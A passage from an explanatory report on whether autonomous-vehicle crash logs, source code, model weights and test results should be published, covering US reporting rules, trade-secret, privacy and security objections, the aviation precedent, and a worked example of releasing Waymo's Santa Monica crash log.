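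The act would add mileage to the federal data, so outsiders could calculate crash rates from a federal source for the first time. It would also remove many crashes from view because it does not cover those in the monthly category, which by NHTSA's estimates make up 2,615 of the 5,425 yearly ADS reports, or 48%. The act would not have covered the Atlanta collision. In January, Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in testimony that a draft of the act required less reporting than NHTSA already did and let manufacturers hide the details of crashes. He also wanted regulators to receive data on disengagements and other events without a collision.

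A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act 12–11 on 10 February, and Congress Docket's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still listed that as the latest action in June. As introduced, the bill would have required NHTSA to finish the rule creating the repository by 30 September 2026, a date that has now passed. A separate bill on vehicle repair and the calibration of driver assistance cleared the full committee 48–1 and was due to join the highway bill, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. But Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the highway bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess.

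NHTSA can also act without Congress. In May 2026 it said it was planning to turn the SGO into a permanent regulation. Unlike the order, a regulation would not lapse in April 2028. NHTSA said the public might be able to comment on the order's scope if it published a proposal, and it promised to consider presenting the data in a more usable form.

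## Whether logs and code should be open to the public

In October 2025 two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Seminole County, Florida, and one in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla's filings to NHTSA show driver assistance engaged and a speed of 0 mph. Tesla had the narratives, software versions and operating-area fields withheld from the public. The remaining record would look the same whether a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there or stopped because its driver no longer responded. The cars' data might show which happened, but the public cannot see it.

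### The case for openness

If logs and code were open, outsiders could check what companies say. Bartneck (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that people can hardly consent to using these vehicles without independent and reliable information about their safety. He points to a 48-page safety report from 2020 in which Waymo said it had tested its vehicles for more than 20 million miles on public roads but gave no figures for injuries or deaths. Waymo has since become much more open about its crashes, though not about its logs.

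*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withholds the narrative on 99.9% of its Level 2 crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The public files still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time of day. Reporters at Electrek recover some of the missing information by converting the time from UTC and looking for a matching fatal crash in the local press. They can then show that driver assistance was on in a crash the press had covered as an ordinary accident, but they cannot find out why the car crashed.

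Open logs could also let rival companies learn from each other's failures. *Safety First* (Krompier, 2017), a law review article, starts from the fatal Tesla crash at Williston in 2016. Tesla used the car's data to improve how its fleet detected a white trailer against a bright sky, but did not give the raw data to other makers. A competitor with the same weakness would have had to discover it separately. Even with the data, Tesla did not solve the problem. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

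Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations who work with data on crashes and near misses. All of them saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that test cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collect the same data over and over. Yet none of them used outside crash or near-miss data to design their own vehicles, which may be because most public datasets contain only uneventful driving. The interviews therefore show that engineers believe in sharing, but not that it has prevented crashes.

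People who share the road with these vehicles may have a claim to the data even if rivals learn nothing from it. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, compare road testing to an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. They apply the principles of the Belmont Report, a foundation of American research ethics, which call for informed consent, more benefit than harm, and a fair division of both. Pedestrians cannot consent individually to every passing car. Unconscious patients cannot consent to emergency medicine research either, but US rules allow it if, among other safeguards, researchers consult the community and publish the results. Goedicke and colleagues want public authorities to consent on residents' behalf, which they can do properly only if they have the data.

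This argument fits testing better than an established taxi service, and human drivers also endanger strangers without publishing anything. But a company can change a whole fleet's behaviour with one update, as Waymo did in August 2025 with the release that made some cars pass school buses, so the people around such a fleet are still exposed to something new. They are owed knowledge of the risk, but a good investigation report might provide that without the log.

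*Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* (2016), a Robohub article by the roboticist Alan Winfield, takes roughly this position. It describes two versions of an imagined case in which a driverless car kills a teenage cyclist. In the first, the maker investigates itself and refuses to share technical details, citing its intellectual property, and the public turns against the technology. In the second, an independent investigation branch gets unlimited access to the data. Within days it gives the public an explanation rather than the log itself, and tells every maker to check for the same fault.

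### What the proposals would require

Goedicke and colleagues propose "proportional information disclosure", under which a company shares more as an event becomes more serious:

| Situation | What the company shares | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Enough to see how the car treats other road users, much as roadside cameras would | Almost immediately |
| Disengagement | Enough for other companies to rebuild the scene and test their own software on it | One to two weeks later |
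| Collision | As much as possible, including what is needed to find the cause | One to two weeks later |

A third party would hold the data in a standard format and decide who may see what, as MITRE does for airlines. This plan addresses a problem that Goedicke and colleagues found in California's disengagement reports. Many of Waymo's entries gave the cause only as an unwanted movement of the vehicle, which is too vague to analyse. The researchers suspect that companies write vaguely partly because the reports are public.

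Krompier's plan would share data with competitors rather than the public. NHTSA would require companies to share their maps and their data on crashes, disengagements and successful avoidance. Companies would be paid for the data they gathered, either through compulsory licences, which let others use it for a set fee, or through a common pool that companies pay to join. The duty to share would end once automated cars had a low enough accident rate. Paying for data would reduce the temptation to leave its collection to others, but somebody would have to set the price, and a company with a poor safety record might have the most valuable crash data to sell.

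Neither plan asks companies to publish source code, and Krompier explicitly excludes algorithms.

### Trade secrets

Companies object mainly that the data would reveal how they design their vehicles. People interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues thought a rival could learn how a company defines a dangerous event, how it builds its machine learning, where its system fails and who might be liable. For example, one engineer's team had worked out that a cyclist hit by a car usually ends up lying on the ground, so the team treats a person lying down as a sign of a serious collision. Another company had employed 600 to 700 people to label its data.

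Krompier replies that the data describes the road, and that a company that defends keeping it secret is in effect wishing that other cars knew less about the road. Companies could still compete on their software, comfort and design. The interviews suggest that data and design are not so easy to separate. One engineer said the data would reveal how the sensors work, and another said it could expose prototypes that never reached production.

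A narrower rule that required the same fields for every reportable crash would avoid much of the problem, because the released data could not show which events a company thinks worth studying or how it labels them. The data would still reveal where the system fails, but that is the information other road users need most.

Companies' own disclosures further weaken the case for secrecy, at least for short crash narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* gives Tesla's account of a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas in September 2026 at about 29 mph with two riders aboard. A similarly short account involving a Level 2 Tesla seems unlikely to help a competitor.

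A company might also sue. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so a government that takes one may have to pay for it. Goedicke and colleagues think a data-sharing rule would survive a lawsuit because it would leave companies free to use their data, apply to everyone and cover a heavily regulated industry. Their argument also relies on the data being anonymous and revealing nothing about the algorithms, so it would be much weaker for a rule that made companies publish their code. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made cigarette companies disclose their products' ingredients.

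### Privacy and security

A robotaxi's log can show who went to a clinic, and its cameras film people who never chose to ride in it. Sandhaus and colleagues report that most of their interviewees' companies already blur faces, and suggest that privacy may be partly an excuse for withholding data. Engineers may underestimate the privacy risk, since they are not the people in the footage. NHTSA removes the day of the crash from its public files, but Electrek's matching shows that this does little to hide the identity of someone whose death was in the news.

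Bose (2015), in *The Black Box Solution to Autonomous Liability*, argues that recorder data should belong to the vehicle's user and that any commercial use should require the user's consent. In a private car, this rule protects the driver and lets them publish the data if the manufacturer won't, but it doesn't protect pedestrians. In a robotaxi, the rule's effect depends on whether "user" means the passenger or the company that runs the car.

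The best reply to the privacy objection is to release less data. Goedicke and colleagues point out that data on a collision need not include where a trip began or ended. But they also want almost immediate access to data on ordinary driving, and this reply does not cover that data.

Removing sensitive material is harder than it looks, as the NTSB found when people rebuilt cockpit voices from sound charts it had published. Scott Manley, who had pointed out the possibility online, said in an NPR story that he should perhaps have alerted the NTSB privately. Security researchers usually report flaws privately. An agency could also pay someone to try to undo its redactions before publishing the material.

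Publication could also create security risks. Someone who has a neural network's weights can calculate small changes to a road sign that would make the network misread it, and can test them on a computer without needing a car. Published code might reveal a way into the system that delivers updates. Supporters of open code answer that more readers will find and report more flaws, and that attackers take products apart anyway. This is a fair answer for code, because programmers can usually fix a flaw quickly, but it is less convincing for weights, because nobody knows how to make a network resist every such attack. An attacker could try to reproduce the failure recorded in a crash log, but a log of one crash is far less useful to attackers than code or weights.

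### Misreading and missing records

Laypeople could easily misread a log. After the two Ford crashes, a newspaper could have published a false story based on the default entry "Moving" or on data that rated a distracted driver as attentive.

Withholding the log does not prevent false stories. Cruise showed journalists a clip that left out the part where its car dragged a pedestrian, and the journalists had nothing to compare it with. An agency can reduce misreading by publishing an explanation of each field in the log, with its default values, as the NTSB did for the Ford data. Some people will still misread the log, but others will be able to correct them.

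The last objection is that companies will record less if they must publish what they record. They already have a reason to record less, because companies that monitor their cars closely must report more crashes. The carmakers' warning that some might switch off their event data recorders and the vague reports in California suggest the same tendency. This evidence doesn't prove that any company has stopped recording something to avoid publicity, but the risk is plausible.

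Manufacturers might record less if their logs were made public, which is a reason to make recording compulsory before making publication compulsory. An airline cannot remove rudder measurements from its flight recorders to avoid embarrassment. The NTSB's recommendation H-26-3, which lists what Level 2 cars should record, would set a minimum that manufacturers could not cut to avoid publicity. They could still stop recording voluntary fields, so a sensible rule might let only investigators see those.

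### How far the aviation precedent goes

The NTSB routinely publishes flight recorder data, sometimes within days. An automated car's log of its speed, detections and commands is the same sort of evidence, because it also records what a machine measured and did. The aviation precedent is therefore a reason to publish the log after a serious crash. It is also a reason to let investigators decide what to release, since they have no product to defend.

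Releasing cockpit sound, by contrast, is banned. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, defends the ban as a way to protect privacy, the integrity of investigations and the families of the dead. Those reasons also apply to sound and video from inside a car and to a remote assistant's voice on a call, but not to a logged brake command.

Aviation protects voluntary reports so that fear of punishment does not keep people from making them. Test drivers and remote assistants deserve similar protection. A car's log does not need it for that reason, because the car records data automatically, though the manufacturer may need an incentive to keep the log complete.

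The aviation precedent gives little support for publishing routine data or code. Airlines share data from ordinary flights through a programme that hides each airline's figures from its competitors. The investigators of the Lion Air crash did not publish the code of MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down. They explained which sensor it read, how far it could move the stabiliser and when it would activate again, which was enough for outsiders to see what was wrong with the design.

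The precedent is also a poor guide to whether test results and risk estimates should be public. The public learned of the FAA's internal estimate of further 737 MAX crashes only because a congressional committee released it after the second crash. If the FAA had published the estimate at once, airlines and passengers could have judged the risk for themselves.

### Five kinds of material

The case for publication is strongest for crash logs. They cover a short period and concern an event that harmed someone or could have, and outsiders need them to check the company's account of it. Removing personal details and a few technical fields resolves most objections.

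**Routine driving logs** are useful mainly in bulk. An outsider checking whether Waymo's school-bus update worked would need counts, such as how often its cars met a stopped bus, but not each passenger's destination. Goedicke and colleagues similarly suggest that a company share the number of pedestrians its cars passed on a street, but not their pictures. Requiring companies to release full logs would also raise legal problems. Airbnb successfully challenged a New York City rule that demanded large amounts of data about its hosts, on the ground that it was an unreasonable search.

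Few members of the public could use source code, since even experts spent more than a year examining Toyota's throttle software. But code also contains rules that anyone could understand in plain language. For example, Uber's software waited one second before braking in an emergency, and Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at motorway speeds. If companies had to publish such rules that way, outsiders could object to them before a crash, and competitors would learn little about how the software worked.

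Model weights are the hardest to justify releasing to the public. A competitor could quickly copy the results of years of training, an attacker could search the weights for weaknesses, and a layperson would see only a long list of numbers. Investigators still need access because they cannot reproduce the network's mistake without the weights. They should get that access in a secure room or through a supervised test run by the company.

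Test results are different because regulators and companies use them to justify putting a vehicle on the road. In April 2026 the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under a UN regulation, then kept its reasoning secret at Tesla's request, according to Popa. An EU-wide vote was due in October, so the decision affected people far beyond the Netherlands. In November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla had answered 21 NHTSA questions about its new robotaxi, but that the public version of the answers contained no information.

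The one good reason for a regulator to keep some tests secret is that a maker could tune its software to pass them. The regulator can address this by holding back a few scenarios for future use. It could still publish the pass marks, the results and its reasons for an approval. Some test data may reveal how a part works, but reporting that a car stopped for a dummy in 19 of 20 runs does not.

### Six forms of access

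The choice is wider than publishing a file or locking it away:

| Form of access | Who can check what | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can check everything in the file | Nobody can take back personal data, secrets or weights once they are out |
| Redacted release | Anyone can check the fields that remain | The company removes too much, or someone reverses the redactions |
| Vetted researchers | Approved teams can examine raw data and publish results | The company chooses friendly teams, or a team leaks the data |
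| Escrow, in which an independent body holds a sealed copy | The body, or an expert it admits, can examine the copy after an agreed event such as a death | Nobody looks until then, and the store attracts thieves |
| Regulator only | Officials can check whatever they have the power and staff to request | The public cannot tell whether officials asked the right questions |
| Court discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit exchange evidence | The other side's experts can examine logs, code and weights relevant to the claim | It comes late, costs a lot and may end in a secret settlement |

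Regulator-only access is the usual arrangement today. The Dutch approval shows its weakness, since the regulator may have examined the system thoroughly but outsiders cannot check whether it did. Court discovery can uncover more than any other form of access. It produced the detailed review of Toyota's code and the recovered video in the Benavides case, but only after people had died, and only because someone could pay for a long lawsuit.

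Giving vetted researchers access may be the easiest step for companies to accept. Several people interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues were more willing to share with universities than with rivals, partly because it would help their company's reputation. A company with that motive might also try to control what researchers publish. Sandhaus and colleagues say universities should refuse any agreement that stops them from publishing enough data for others to repeat the work. An independent body could also choose the researchers, so that a company could not reject its critics.

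A redacted release of crash logs works best if a regulator holds the complete file. The company could publish a hash of each part, including the parts it withholds. A court or researcher who later opened a withheld part could use its hash to check whether anyone had changed it since the hash was published. Publishing hashes costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about the contents, but it cannot show that the original record was complete.

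### Releasing the Santa Monica log

Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows how these choices would work. Waymo said its technology "immediately detected" the child as she began to emerge from behind an SUV. The company contacted NHTSA the same day and, according to NHTSA (2026), filed its formal crash report on 28 January.

Waymo has not published the log, so the fields below are ones that such a log would normally contain, together with a few related records:

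| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, braking and steering from 30 seconds before impact until the car stopped | Publish | They test Waymo's speed figures and identify nobody |
| Software version and assumed speed limit | Publish | The crash was about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone, so the limit the car was using matters |
| Position and type of each detected object, and when the car first detected it | Publish, with distances measured from the point of impact | They test the claim of immediate detection and may show whether the SUV was queuing or double-parked |
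| The child's predicted path and the car's chosen plan | Publish | They show when the software began to treat her as a hazard |
| Plans the software considered and rejected | Withhold, but give to investigators | They could show a competitor how the software ranks its options |
| Video from the outside cameras | Blur and delay | Other children and drivers appear in it, and the family should have a say first |
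| Raw lidar data | Withhold, but admit vetted researchers | It may reveal how the sensor works, and the object positions are enough for most checks |
| Video and sound from inside the car | Withhold | The car was empty, and earlier footage would show the last passenger |
| The route before the 30 seconds | Withhold | It could show where that passenger came from |
| Messages to and from remote assistance | Publish without the agent's name, or state that there were none | A wrong answer from an agent preceded the illegal pass in Austin |
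| The child's name and medical records | Withhold | The general severity of her injuries is enough |
| Settings and results of the human-driver model | Publish | Waymo used the model's 14 mph result to defend its car |

If the car dropped off its passenger within those 30 seconds, the public record should start after it pulled away. The footage should show the child only as a plain shape, because her clothes or the way she runs could identify her even if her face is hidden. Her classmates will know who she is anyway, so the aim is to stop strangers from finding out and to keep footage of her injury from circulating.

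Investigators may also want to hold back the numbers for a few weeks while they interview witnesses, whose memories the data could influence. A delay of several years would defeat the purpose of releasing them, since Waymo's own account of the crash appeared within five days. The law bars the NTSB from posting the car's video, so Waymo would have to release it. If Waymo is a party to the investigation, it would need the board's agreement to do so while the case is open.

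With the published fields, an outsider could measure how quickly the car reacted. Waymo reported that the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which would take about 0.6 seconds and 3.2 metres at a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared. If the child became visible 8.8 metres from the car, the distance that fits Waymo's figure for a human driver with a one-second reaction, the car travelled 5.6 metres, or for nearly three-quarters of a second, before it began to brake. The child could still have been "immediately detected", because detecting her and braking are separate steps, but a reader might take the phrase to mean a faster response. The log would give the actual distance, braking rate and delay in place of these estimates. It would need at least ten samples a second, because at one a second all of the braking could fall between two samples.

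No one could tell from the log whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones. To assess that intended behavior, outsiders would need the company's rule for passing a line of stopped cars near a school at drop-off time. Waymo could publish such a rule in a sentence or two, without releasing any code.
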